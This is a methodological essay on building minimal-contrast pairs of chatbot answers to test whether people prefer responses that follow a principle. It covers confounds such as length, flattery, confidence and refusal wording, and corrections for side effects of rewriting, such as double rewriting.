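The PRISM coefficient may be a poor guide to how much layout matters elsewhere. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons from general chatbot arenas, where visitors vote on pairs of answers, but to only 20% in PRISM. Friendliness and politeness seemed more relevant in PRISM than in the arena data.

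### Warmth and flattery

If you ask a model for a more respectful answer, it may also thank the user, praise the question and agree with whatever the user believes. Raters may then prefer that answer because they like the praise, rather than because it is more respectful.

Deleting stock phrases is not enough to prevent this. The number of phrases like "great question" had almost no relation to ratings in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score conversations from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery. Each additional point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after they accounted for length and three other traits. The two studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that an answer can flatter without stock phrases, for instance by calling a weak business plan promising.

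Matching the length won't remove flattery either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, longer answers were somewhat more sycophantic overall, but the relationship reversed in a category called Egotistical Validation, where the most flattering answers were short and effusive. Lamparth and colleagues looked at answers to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

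The designer should therefore decide what both answers conclude about the user's idea before writing either, and then allow praise in both or in neither. For the bread question, both answers would say that the dough rose for too long, and only one would add a condescending remark. However, a neutral tone can sound cold, especially to someone who is upset, and some people who endorsed "AI should be respectful" may also have had warmth in mind. If so, warmth belongs in the specification and the designer should not remove it. Pairs built to measure the effect of flattery can help here.

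### Confidence

Confidence is the target attribute in the vitamin D pair, but for most other principles it changes as a side effect. An answer that presents several viewpoints will include phrases like "some people argue", where a one-sided answer states the claim directly. An answer written for a child will probably leave out the qualifications. These differences matter because readers use confidence to judge accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were.

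The designer can hold confidence fixed by using the same verb in both answers for each claim they share. If one answer says a medicine "may cause" drowsiness, the other shouldn't say it "causes" drowsiness. Warnings need a separate check, since "consult a doctor" can appear next to a claim stated with complete certainty.

The same level of confidence may not suit both answers. Wording that is suitably careful in a balanced answer can seem oddly hesitant in one that leaves out the main objection to a claim. Choosing questions where the facts both answers share are well established helps, but the result is then less informative about how the principle works where the facts are in doubt.

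### Refusal wording and helpfulness

Models often follow principles about harm or caution by refusing to help, or by helping after a disclaimer that begins "As an AI". Raters may then reject the answer that follows the principle because of the disclaimer or the lack of help, even if they agree with the principle itself.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that people were less satisfied with an AI's refusals than with its false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The 599 participants each rated replies to 18 questions. Some replies were true, some were false, and in most conditions some were refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or almost identically. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them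 from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, the increase was much smaller and not statistically significant.

A test that involves refusals should therefore use one fixed sentence for them, with or without a reason, and show each rater about the same number of refusals. If the principle doesn't require a refusal, neither answer should contain refusal or disclaimer language. A standard sentence may be blunter than what a good chatbot would write, so the result applies only to that wording.

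Helpfulness needs a separate check, because an answer can avoid refusing and still leave out what the user needs. The designer can list the necessary information, such as the oven temperature and baking time, and require both answers to include all of it. This limits the prompts to cases where following the principle doesn't make the answer less helpful. A preference for the answer that follows the principle then shows that people like the behavior when they lose no help, but not how much help they would give up for it. In some cases the behavior itself consists of withholding help, such as a doubtful health claim, so the designer can't make the two answers equally helpful.

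### Accuracy and fluency

A longer compliant answer will usually make more claims, and each one could be wrong. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers several reasons why accuracy declines in longer texts, including the possibility that a model uses its high-confidence facts first and then has to rely on doubtful ones. Raters may miss these errors, since PRISM participants tended to see longer answers as more factual.

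The remedy is to write down the claims first, check them, and allow both answers to make only those claims. This takes time and rules out topics that the designer can't check. To test accuracy itself, the designer needs a true and a false answer that are otherwise alike. Nahar and colleagues first had a model write a true answer, which they verified. They then gave the model that answer and parallel instructions for writing a false one, which kept the topic and format similar. They compared each false answer with a reference and kept it only if two other language models agreed that it did not imply the true one.

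A third answer can show whether length still has an effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses three answers to each school mathematics question: a concise correct one, a wordy correct one and an incorrect one. A preference between the two correct answers can't come from correctness, so it shows the effect of wordiness. The same design would work for other principles, with two compliant answers of different lengths and one non-compliant answer.

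Editing only one of the answers can make it less fluent. If you insert a flag into a finished paragraph, the next sentence may no longer follow from the one before it, and if you delete an insult, you may leave a "however" with nothing to contrast with. Readers notice these breaks, and coherent answers got higher ratings in PRISM. To avoid this, the designer can put the target sentence at the end of a paragraph, where removing it leaves the rest intact. But a flag there may be easier to overlook than one next to the claim, which would make the difference under test smaller. If the flag has to go in the middle, the designer can rewrite the sentences around it and use the new versions in both answers.

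## Ways to generate the two answers

A test of one principle may need dozens of pairs of answers, so a language model usually writes them and a person checks them. The methods differ mainly in how much the two answers have in common from the start. Answers that a model writes independently share only the prompt. If one answer is a revision of the other, they share a draft, and if both come from a template, they share most of their sentences.

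| Method | What goes in | How the pair arises | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample twice and judge | A prompt and the principle | One model answers twice, and a judge picks the answer that follows the principle better | Both answers comply, or neither does |
| Prompt for viewpoints | A prompt and several opinions on how to answer it | A model writes one answer for each opinion | The answers also differ in facts, advice and tone |
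| Prompt separately for compliance and violation | A prompt and two opposite instructions | A model writes each answer from scratch | The violation becomes a caricature |
| Revise one answer | A finished answer and the attribute to change | A model changes that attribute and copies the rest | The model changes other things too |
| Fill in a template | The specification and the shared sentences | A writer drafts both answers together and varies only the key phrases | The text is stilted, or the key phrases bring in new facts |
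| Sample many and select | A prompt, many drafts and a score for the attribute | A program picks two drafts that differ in the attribute and little else | No two drafts match well |

### Writing the answers independently

The easiest method is to give one model the same prompt twice. Its output is partly random, so the answers differ. A judge, usually another model, then picks the one that follows the principle better.

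The judge has to choose one answer even when the two don't differ on the principle. The typical judge prompt in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) allows only "1" or "2" as a verdict. A model that tends to express doubt will probably do so both times it is asked about vitamin D, and the judge will then label one answer "non-compliant" even though both express doubt. The designer can add a "no difference" option and discard the pairs that receive it, but that may leave very few.

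Prompting separately for compliance and violation avoids this. One instruction tells the model to say that the evidence is uncertain, and the other tells it to say nothing about certainty. The pair should then differ in the target attribute, but the two drafts still share only the prompt. The instructions can also have side effects. A model told to "break the principle" may write that vitamin D *definitely* doesn't prevent colds, which the specification rules out. It may also refuse to write the non-compliant answer if the principle prohibits something like racist remarks.

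It helps to describe the behavior in the instruction instead of naming the principle, and to give the model the same list of claims for both answers. Showing the model the first answer before it writes the second, as Nahar and colleagues did, is close to asking it to revise the first.

### Writing answers for different opinions

The largest public example of this method is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers to prompts where the best behavior is a matter of opinion. Each prompt had four answers. The researchers generated three to cover different realistic opinions on how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the answers to 5 to 20 prompts, explained each ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer to each prompt.

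OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Answers that take different positions are well suited to ranking because most participants can find one near their own view, and the ranking shows which approach they favor overall. Four ordinary samples from one model might all take the same position, so people would be ranking little more than wording.

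Ranking answers doesn't show why people favor one over another. Suppose a user asks whether astrology can help them choose a partner. One answer says there is no evidence that it can, and another explains what astrologers would advise. The first is more truthful, but it is also more critical of the user's beliefs and less willing to do what the user asked. Someone who ranks it higher could be endorsing any of these qualities. Even with four answers, which make six possible pairs, every pair may differ in more than one respect.

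OpenAI faced this problem when it tried to turn the rankings into changes to the Model Spec. It tried having a reasoning model look for patterns of disagreement and propose new rules, and also having a researcher read the responses and propose rules. The researcher noticed, and the automated approach missed, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI writes that deciding whether comments on one conversation support a general rule "is not an exact science", and that settling the question would require asking people directly about the proposed rule and its effects.

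For testing a single principle, this method is more useful before the designer builds the pair. Rankings and explanations can suggest which behavior people disagree about, and the designer can then build a minimal-contrast pair for that behavior.

### Revising one answer

A *rewriter* is a language model told to change one attribute of a response and leave the rest alone. An early and influential example is CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), a method D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed for making training data. They had a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revise answers from the model they wanted to train, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They instructed GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher and "minimally improve" a student's work, copying everything that needed no correction and not mentioning that the text was a revision. Each revision was then paired with the original as the preferred answer.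 They discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which usually meant that the rewriter had misunderstood the task. They obtained 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

The researchers compared these pairs with three alternatives. In one, Llama answered twice and GPT-4-turbo chose the better answer. Another used other models' answers, which a judge had already compared. In the control, called "Stronger Preferred", GPT-4-turbo wrote its own answer from scratch and the researchers always labelled it as preferred. Word overlap in the table below is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. The last column gives Llama's largest gain on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers, after training on each set with the same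 method. Llama scored 41.45% before this training.

| How the pair arose | Word overlap | Edit distance (characters) | Largest gain in test score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and a revision of it (CLAIR) | 43.11% | 1,108 | +7.65 |
| Two answers from Llama | 39.06% | 1,258 | +4.65 |
| Answers from other models | 18.05% | 1,203 | +0.80 |
| Llama's answer and a new one from GPT-4-turbo (Stronger Preferred) | 24.35% | 1,607 | −1.70 |

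GPT-4-turbo wrote all the preferred answers in both the top and bottom rows, so if Llama had improved merely by learning from a better writer, both sets should have helped. Only the set in which GPT-4-turbo had edited Llama's own text did. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the number of irrelevant differences in the control pairs, since in this kind of training the model learns from any difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

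CLAIR did not always do better. Stronger Preferred beat it when Llama was trained only to imitate the preferred answers. On a second benchmark, where a model judges the answers, the pairs that Llama wrote itself did slightly better.

For testing a principle, the overlap figures are less encouraging than the training results. Pairs made by revision had only four percentage points more word overlap than pairs made by sampling twice. The average edit distance was 1,108 characters, more than three times the length of a 50-word answer.

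The edits were small, but they could still change more than one attribute. The rewriter was told to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging. In a published example, the user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. The original answer miscounts the Parisian restaurants as two, and the revision corrects this to three. The revision also adds a percentage, calls Paris an "iconic" culinary capital, and drops the original's closing question to the user. Someone may prefer the revision because the count is correct or just because the prose is livelier.

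A designer can keep the procedure but replace the three qualities in the instruction with the one behavior in the specification. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest also telling the rewriter not to lengthen the text.

One way to limit the edits is to have the model find the relevant words before it changes anything. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o identify the words in an answer that were relevant to one attribute, such as assertiveness or clarity, and then change the text around those words. For comparison, GPT-4o also rewrote the answers without a target attribute. On a dataset of long answers, the targeted rewrites had an edit distance of 0.31 from the originals, against 0.44 for the untargeted ones, where 0 means identical. The distance in meaning, estimated with a language model, was 0.07 against 0.18.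 On one set of short answers, the targeted rewrites stayed closer in meaning but changed slightly more of the wording (0.61 against 0.59), perhaps because little of the text in a two-sentence answer is unrelated to the attribute.

**Rewriting in both directions.** In CLAIR, the rewriter always produced the preferred answer, so any habit it has, such as smoothing the prose, always appears in the preferred answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that makes training data for reward models by rewriting in both directions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that matter for a question and lists what raises or lowers each one. It then upgrades a rejected answer on one attribute at a time and degrades a preferred answer in the same way, with instructions to preserve everything else. Each rewrite is checked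 with another prompt and marked "Pass" or "Fail".

A worked example shows how hard the attributes are to separate. The user wants a table of two causes of global warming, and the five attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To make the answer less accurate, Gemini writes that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and keeps the table as it was, which is roughly what a designer would want. But to make the answer less clear, Gemini deletes the explanation of how the gases trap heat, which also makes it less complete. The less concise version opens with "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" and adds that the gases absorb infrared radiation, so it is also friendlier and more informative. All three rewrites passed the check, and the only "Fail" among the example's ten verdicts was for the more concise version.

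Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing the target feature can change others too. To address this, they place the same two answers under an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally. In their experiments, reward models trained with such ties or other neutral pairs did better than models trained on the targeted rewrites alone. Human raters can't be trained to ignore a feature in this way, so a designer has to measure the changes the rewriter makes without being asked, for instance by running its output through a second rewrite.

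Crome's prompts require a "significantly" better or worse answer, and the check rejects subtle changes. Such large edits suit a training set, but the vitamin D specification allows only one sentence of moderate doubt, so a designer would have to put that limit in both prompts.

### Filling in a template

A writer can draft both answers together, deciding in advance which phrases will differ, instead of editing a finished answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* for a dataset about steering a model's personality, sentiment and language. They gave a language model a question and a concept, such as pride, and had it write one answer that shows the concept and one that shows the opposite. The two answers had to be under 100 tokens each, share the same structure, and differ only in the few phrases that carry the concept. The dataset has 7,560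 such pairs.

The examples in their prompt show what can go wrong even with so little text to control. For pride, the question is "Who helped you with this project?" In one answer, the speaker says "I drove the vision and execution", and in the other, that "they" did. The few words that differ also change the facts about who did the work. A rater might prefer the second answer because they dislike boasting, or because it answers the question about who helped.

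In the example for empathy, the user asks about survival rates for a breed of dog. Both answers give an average of 12.3 years. One then expresses sympathy for the user's loss, while the other adds that environmental factors account for 15% of the variance. The unsympathetic answer therefore contains a statistic that the sympathetic one lacks.

The prompt in this example is also a problem, because the user never mentioned a loss. Xu and colleagues rewrote their questions to invite a different concept from the one under test, so that the wording would not give the tested concept away. That makes sense for testing whether a steering method works even when the question invites something else. In a test of what people want, the same mismatch would make the sympathetic answer look strange, and raters might reject it for that reason.

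Both pairs also contrast a behavior with its opposite, but a template can handle omission just as easily. The designer writes the shared sentences, marks the place for the target sentence, and leaves that place empty in the non-compliant answer. Templates work less well for qualities without a fixed place in the text. Respect, for example, depends on word choice throughout an answer, so revision usually works better.

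### Choosing from many drafts

The last method involves no editing. A model writes many drafts for the same prompt, and a program looks for two that differ a lot in the wanted way and little otherwise. Huang and Goyal measure this with a ratio, the distance-calibrated reward margin or DCRM:

DCRM = ( σ(reward gap) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + probability gap + 1 )

The reward gap, the difference between the scores a reward model gives the two drafts, represents the wanted difference. The edit distance counts changed tokens. The probability gap measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model being trained is to write one draft than the other. Together, the edit distance and probability gap represent the total difference, and the 1 keeps the division stable when they are small.

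The usual way to choose from a pool is to pair the drafts with the highest and lowest reward. Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead. With five drafts per prompt from a small Llama 3.2 model, this lowered the average edit distance from 434 tokens to 356, while the average reward gap fell only from 0.042 to 0.036. Training the model on the new pairs raised its win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval from 22.8% to 24.8%.

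They also tried leaving the reward gap out of the ratio, so that the program chose the most similar drafts. This lowered a Llama 2 model's win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%, not far above the 12.6% it scored before training. Choosing drafts only for their similarity had removed the useful difference between them along with the noise.

To test a principle, the designer would replace the general reward score with a score for the target attribute. The ratio can then favor a pair whose gap on that attribute is so small that raters may hardly notice it. Leaving the probability gap aside, suppose that one pair has a gap of 1 on the target attribute and 50 edits, and another has a gap of 0.25 and 10 edits. The ratios are 0.231/51 = 0.0045 and 0.062/11 = 0.0057, so the program picks the second pair. It would be better to set a minimum gap on the target attribute first, and then choose the pair with the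 fewest other differences.

The method's strength is that a model actually wrote both answers. But an edit distance of 356 tokens is far from minimal. When GPT-4o-mini named the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs, fewer than 45% of those differences were wanted, even in the best of the selected datasets. A much larger pool should contain closer matches, but pairs of long drafts that differ in only one sentence will always be rare.

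### The vitamin D pair, written out

The four answers below are invented responses to "Does taking vitamin D prevent colds?" The first two form a loose pair, the kind that separate prompts for compliance and violation might produce.

Loose pair, compliant answer:

> Vitamin D probably won't stop you from catching a cold, but the evidence is uncertain. Some trials found a small benefit and others found none. Washing your hands and sleeping well may help more. It's a good idea to ask your doctor before starting a supplement.

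Loose pair, non-compliant answer:

> No. Vitamin D definitely does not prevent colds, so don't waste your money on it.

The other two follow the specification and come from a single template.

Minimal-contrast pair, compliant answer:

> For most people, taking vitamin D does not prevent colds, though the evidence is uncertain and could change. Viruses cause colds and spread through droplets and shared surfaces. Washing your hands regularly lowers your risk of catching one. Vitamin D is still worth getting because your body needs it to keep bones healthy.

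Minimal-contrast pair, non-compliant answer:

> For most people, taking vitamin D does not prevent colds. Viruses cause colds and spread from person to person through droplets and shared surfaces. Washing your hands regularly lowers your risk of catching one. Vitamin D is still worth getting because your body needs it to keep bones healthy.

| Feature | Loose pair | Minimal-contrast pair |
|---|---|---|
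| **Says that the evidence is uncertain (target)** | **Only the compliant answer** | **Only the compliant answer** |
| Strength of the main claim | "Probably won't" against "definitely does not" | Same |
| Results of trials | Only the compliant answer | In neither |
| Tips on avoiding colds | Only the compliant answer | Same |
| Referral to a doctor | Only the compliant answer | In neither |
| Advice about money | Only the non-compliant answer | In neither |
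| Tone | Friendly against curt | Same |
| Layout | List against plain text | Same |
| Length | 49 words against 15 | 60 words against 50 |

The loose pair has eight off-target differences, and most of them favor the compliant answer. If 80% of raters chose the compliant answer, the designer would learn almost nothing about the flag. In the minimal-contrast pair, the only off-target difference left is that the flagged answer is ten words longer. Deleting its sentence about washing hands would make the lengths equal.

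Word overlap, counted in distinct words, is 5% for the loose pair and 88% for the minimal-contrast pair. But deleting "not" from the last answer would reverse its main claim and still leave a 98% overlap with the original. Overlap is therefore good for finding pairs whose wording differs too much, but someone still has to read the remaining pairs to check for differences in meaning.

### Tight control and natural text

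The vitamin D template works well because the doubt fits in its own sentence. But chatbots often express doubt in other ways, such as the "probably" in the loose pair. Adding "probably" to the claim would change only one word and read naturally, but many raters would miss it. The minimal-contrast pair tests a separate sentence of doubt, and people might feel differently about doubt expressed throughout the answer.

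The problem is greater for tone. To test respect with the collapsed bread example, a designer could give both answers the same courteous explanation and add "Most people work this out the first time" to one. This controls the difference tightly, but the result is a polite answer with one rude sentence, whereas a truly condescending answer would be condescending throughout. A rewriter could make the whole answer condescending, but would probably change the explanation too.

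Near-identical answers also draw attention to the difference between them. A rater who sees the same paragraph twice, once with an extra sentence, will focus on judging that sentence. Chatbot users see only one answer and may skim past the same sentence.

One workable compromise is to start with a real chatbot answer and edit it as little as possible. The designer samples several answers, picks one that already makes the right claims, and adds or removes only the target sentence, which leaves one answer in the pair unedited. The unedited answer should be the compliant one in half of the pairs and the non-compliant one in the other half, so that any preference raters have for unedited text doesn't favor either kind of answer.

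If control and naturalness still conflict, control should usually take priority, as long as both answers are equally awkward. BLiMP's odd sentences did little harm because both sentences in a pair were equally odd. The designer can then add a smaller set of natural, less closely matched pairs. If raters choose the flagged answer 70% of the time in the closely matched pairs but 50% in the natural ones, they value the flag when they notice it, but in ordinary answers they either overlook it or care more about something else.

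## Correcting for changes the rewriting model makes unasked

A rewriter asked to add a sentence of doubt to an answer may also fix a typo, smooth a clumsy phrase and make the tone more formal. Raters may then prefer the rewrite for its better prose. To prevent this, a designer can put both answers through the rewriter so that both are polished. Alternatively, the designer can add a control, a rewrite with a similar amount of editing but without the target attribute.

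### What rewriters change out of habit

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured these habits by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, then comparing 13 features of style before and after. All three models changed each feature in the same direction. For example, they all used fewer contractions, fewer first-person pronouns and longer words. The direction was the same whether the prompt asked them to improve the story or just rewrite it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction. It did more to stop the models from adding flourishes than from removing contractions.

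Asking for small edits doesn't solve the problem either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models student essays about self-driving cars. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, such shifts were typically under 5%. The models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may account for some of the changes. But in one edit meant to correct only grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the claim that the benefits of self-driving cars don't outweigh the drawbacks.

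People wrote all of these texts. A chatbot's answer usually has fewer typos and contractions, so a rewriter will probably change it less.

Some unrequested changes also depend on the text. In *CLEAR* (2025), models asked to improve short arguments made the English ones more negative and one set of German ones more positive. A designer can reduce this problem by comparing two rewrites of the same text.

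### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed this idea to find out what reward models reward. Let W be 1 if an answer has the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For each answer y, imagine two versions, y(1) and y(0), that are identical except for W. The *average treatment effect*, a term from the statistics of experiments, is the average difference in their scores:

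ATE = average of [ r(y(1)) − r(y(0)) ]

This is the term w₀d₀ from the weighted sum, averaged over many answers. Only one of the two versions exists, so the rewriting model has to produce the other. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that adds the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is one that removes it. *Single rewriting* compares the original with its rewrite. *Double rewriting* rewrites that rewrite and compares the two rewrites.

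| Method | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewriting | r(y) − r(Re(y, 0)) | r(Re(y, 1)) − r(y) |
| Double rewriting | r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) | r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

In Reber and colleagues' example, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model scores it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars") and also fixes the typos without being asked. The score rises to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrites this version to start with a vowel again ("It was great to see"), and the score stays at −5.6.

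- Single rewriting: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
- Double rewriting: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Single rewriting makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points. The typos actually cause the difference, and double rewriting removes them from both sides of the comparison.

The original is still useful for checking the rewriter. It has the same value of W as the rewrite of the rewrite, so any difference between their scores comes from unasked changes. Here the difference is two points.

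Averaging the differences over originals that have the attribute gives the effect of removing it, and averaging over originals that lack it gives the effect of adding it. The ATE is the average of these two effects, weighted by the number of originals of each kind. Reber and colleagues warn that the two effects can differ considerably, as human preferences are often asymmetric too. If chatbots rarely flag uncertainty today and the question is whether they should start, the effect of adding a flag is more relevant.

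A designer using this method with human raters would show them the two rewrites, which conflicts with the earlier advice to leave one answer in each pair unedited. Double rewriting makes most sense for attributes like respect, where the rewriter has to change words throughout the answer.

### When the errors cancel

The score of an answer can be split into two parts. Let t(W) be the part that depends on the target attribute and on things the rewriter never touches, such as the topic. Let e be the part that depends on everything the rewriter might change, such as typos and tone. For an original that has the attribute, the scores are:

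- original: t(1) + e₀
- rewrite: t(0) + e₁
- rewrite of the rewrite: t(1) + e₂

Single rewriting then gives t(1) − t(0) + (e₀ − e₁), and double rewriting gives t(1) − t(0) + (e₂ − e₁). The second bracket should be closer to zero because it compares two rewritten texts, while the first compares an untouched text with a rewritten one.

It averages exactly zero under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unasked changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be equally likely to fix typos when adding the attribute and when removing it. The changes can vary between rewrites, as long as e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution.

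The other assumption is that the two parts of the score add together. This fails if, for example, readers forgive clumsy phrasing in a warm answer but not in a cold one. The value of warmth then depends on how polished the answer is, and double rewriting measures it only for polished answers.

Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true effect on average. It is also consistent, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve the error. The proof also requires that scores are bounded and that the originals are a random sample containing both kinds. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work, and not as facts about real rewriters. Because the result concerns averages, e₂ may still differ from e₁ in any single pair, so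 a designer who builds only five pairs can't count on the errors canceling.

The formal version of the first assumption also rules out a rewriter that keeps improving the text with each pass. If an answer has 40 typos and each pass fixes half of those left, the first rewrite has 20 and the second has 10. There is some evidence that extra passes matter. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models process a text up to 50 times in a row, each working on the previous one's output. The later texts often differed significantly from those after one pass in toxicity, positivity, difficulty or length. Those models are now old and two passes are far fewer than 50, but a designer can easily check for continued improvement with a third rewrite. The first and third rewrites have the same value of W, so they should look and score alike.

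Using equal numbers of originals that comply with the principle and originals that don't also helps. In each pair, the answer that has gone through the rewriter twice is the one that matches the original on compliance, so it is the compliant answer in half the pairs. If the second pass adds the same amount of polish whether or not the answer complies, its effect cancels in the average.

### How well it worked on reward models

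Checking an estimate requires knowing the true effect, so Reber and colleagues built tests where they knew it at least approximately. In the vowel test, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. The more typos they added, the more a starting vowel appeared to lower the score under both single rewriting and the naive method, which compares the average scores of the original reviews with and without the attribute. The double-rewriting estimate stayed near zero throughout. The test favored double rewriting, though, because GPT-4o corrects typos in nearly every rewrite, in either direction.

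In a second test, they used a program that scores how positive a text is, which shouldn't depend on length. They selected film reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly often the long ones. The naive method gave large false effects of length. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but only those from single rewriting drifted further from zero as the imbalance grew. In a third test, of helpfulness, the true effect was unknown, but the estimate should have stayed constant as helpful answers became more complex. Double rewriting again gave the most stable estimates.

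Reber and colleagues then compared the naive method with double rewriting on leading reward models. The apparent effect of length was much smaller with double rewriting, and they suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. One model, whose developers had tried to correct several biases, including length, had improved less than it appeared to under the naive method.

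These results are about reward models, so they don't overturn the associations between length and human ratings in PRISM, but they give another reason to doubt that length itself causes all of the difference. It is also hard to say exactly what the length test measured, because GPT-4o was told to make answers longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else", which is strictly impossible when extra words add content.

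Like double rewriting, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites in both directions. It checks whether a behavior explains a reward model's choice by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation counts as supported only if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. When GPT-4o proposed the explanations for one reward model, 46% passed the first test, 44% the second and 36% both. More than a fifth of the explanations that passed the first test therefore failed the second.

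Requiring both makes sense because polish raises the score whether the rewriter adds or removes the behavior, so it helps an explanation pass the first test and makes the second harder to pass. If the behavior is worth 1 point and polish 0.4, adding the behavior raises the score by 1.4 and removing it lowers the score by 0.6. The average is 1, the true value, obtained without rewriting any text twice. But this works only if both kinds of originals need the same amount of polish. Single rewriting failed in the vowel test because only one kind had typos.

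### What double rewriting can't remove

Some changes come with the target attribute every time, and neither a second rewrite nor an even mix of originals corrects for them, because they depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a rewriter adds a ten-word flag to the plain 50-word vitamin D answer, along with a 15-word sentence about the immune system. When it removes the flag, it removes the other sentence too. Single and double rewriting therefore both compare a 75-word answer with a 50-word one.

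Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, found that when they asked Llama 3.3 to make texts harder to read, it also made them more formal. It was worse at making a text harder but less formal than at changing both in the same direction. A designer who tests whether answers should be easy to understand could therefore end up testing informality as well. Telling a model not to change anything else still left large side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request worked better, although each doubling of the number of rewrites improved the result only slightly.

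A model asked to change the tone of a response can also change a fact. In one of Reber and colleagues' published samples, the original says that potatoes, tomatoes, okra and several other foods "are popular choices". Asked for a more negative tone, GPT-4o wrote that they "are unpopular choices". Asked to make that positive again, it wrote that they "offer unique and exciting options!" A reader who prefers the last version to the negative one may like its tone or may not want to grow or cook something unpopular.

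Double rewriting can also hide a real effect, because a rewriter can't restore information that an earlier rewrite deleted. Another published sample starts with a helpful summary of anxiety treatments. The less helpful version is "There are pills and talking." When GPT-4o rewrote this to be helpful again, it no longer had the summary and produced a request for more details from the user.

| Version of the answer | Score |
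|---|---|
| Original, helpful | 0.164 |
| Rewrite, unhelpful | 0.047 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite, meant to be helpful | 0.040 |

Here the estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.117 with single rewriting and −0.007 with double rewriting. The second figure is wrong because the final answer isn't helpful. This failure isn't rare. Reber and colleagues show eight randomly chosen samples for helpfulness, seven of which start from a helpful answer. In three of those seven, the final "helpful" version scored below the unhelpful one.

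A small effect under double rewriting may therefore mean either that the attribute doesn't matter or that the rewriter failed to put it back. Someone has to read the second rewrites to find out which. It also helps to give the rewriter the specification's list of claims on both passes, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from a damaged text.

### Adding a control rewrite

A *control rewrite* starts from the same original and goes through a similar amount of editing, but the rewriter isn't asked for the target attribute. Raters then compare it with the rewrite that has the attribute. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers used such a rewrite in a large study with human participants.

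The CoVal dataset grew out of the company's *Collective alignment* study. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. For the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the answer should include data from real trials, and another is that it should give arguments on both sides. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For each prompt, a shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four popular criteria that are compatible with each other.

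Each answer gets a score for how well it meets the criteria. In CoVal-core, the score is the share of criteria it satisfies. In the full version, criteria count for more if participants rated them more strongly or if more people rated them.

To check whether these scores predict what people prefer, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 140 of the prompts. It had 982 participants, of whom 685 had taken part in the first study and 297 were new. For each prompt, participants ranked three answers:

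- the answer that the crowd had ranked highest in the first study
- a rewrite of it that added criteria from the full dataset, one per round, for up to three rounds
- a "rubric-blind" rewrite of it, with the same number of rounds, in which the model aimed only for general helpfulness and clarity

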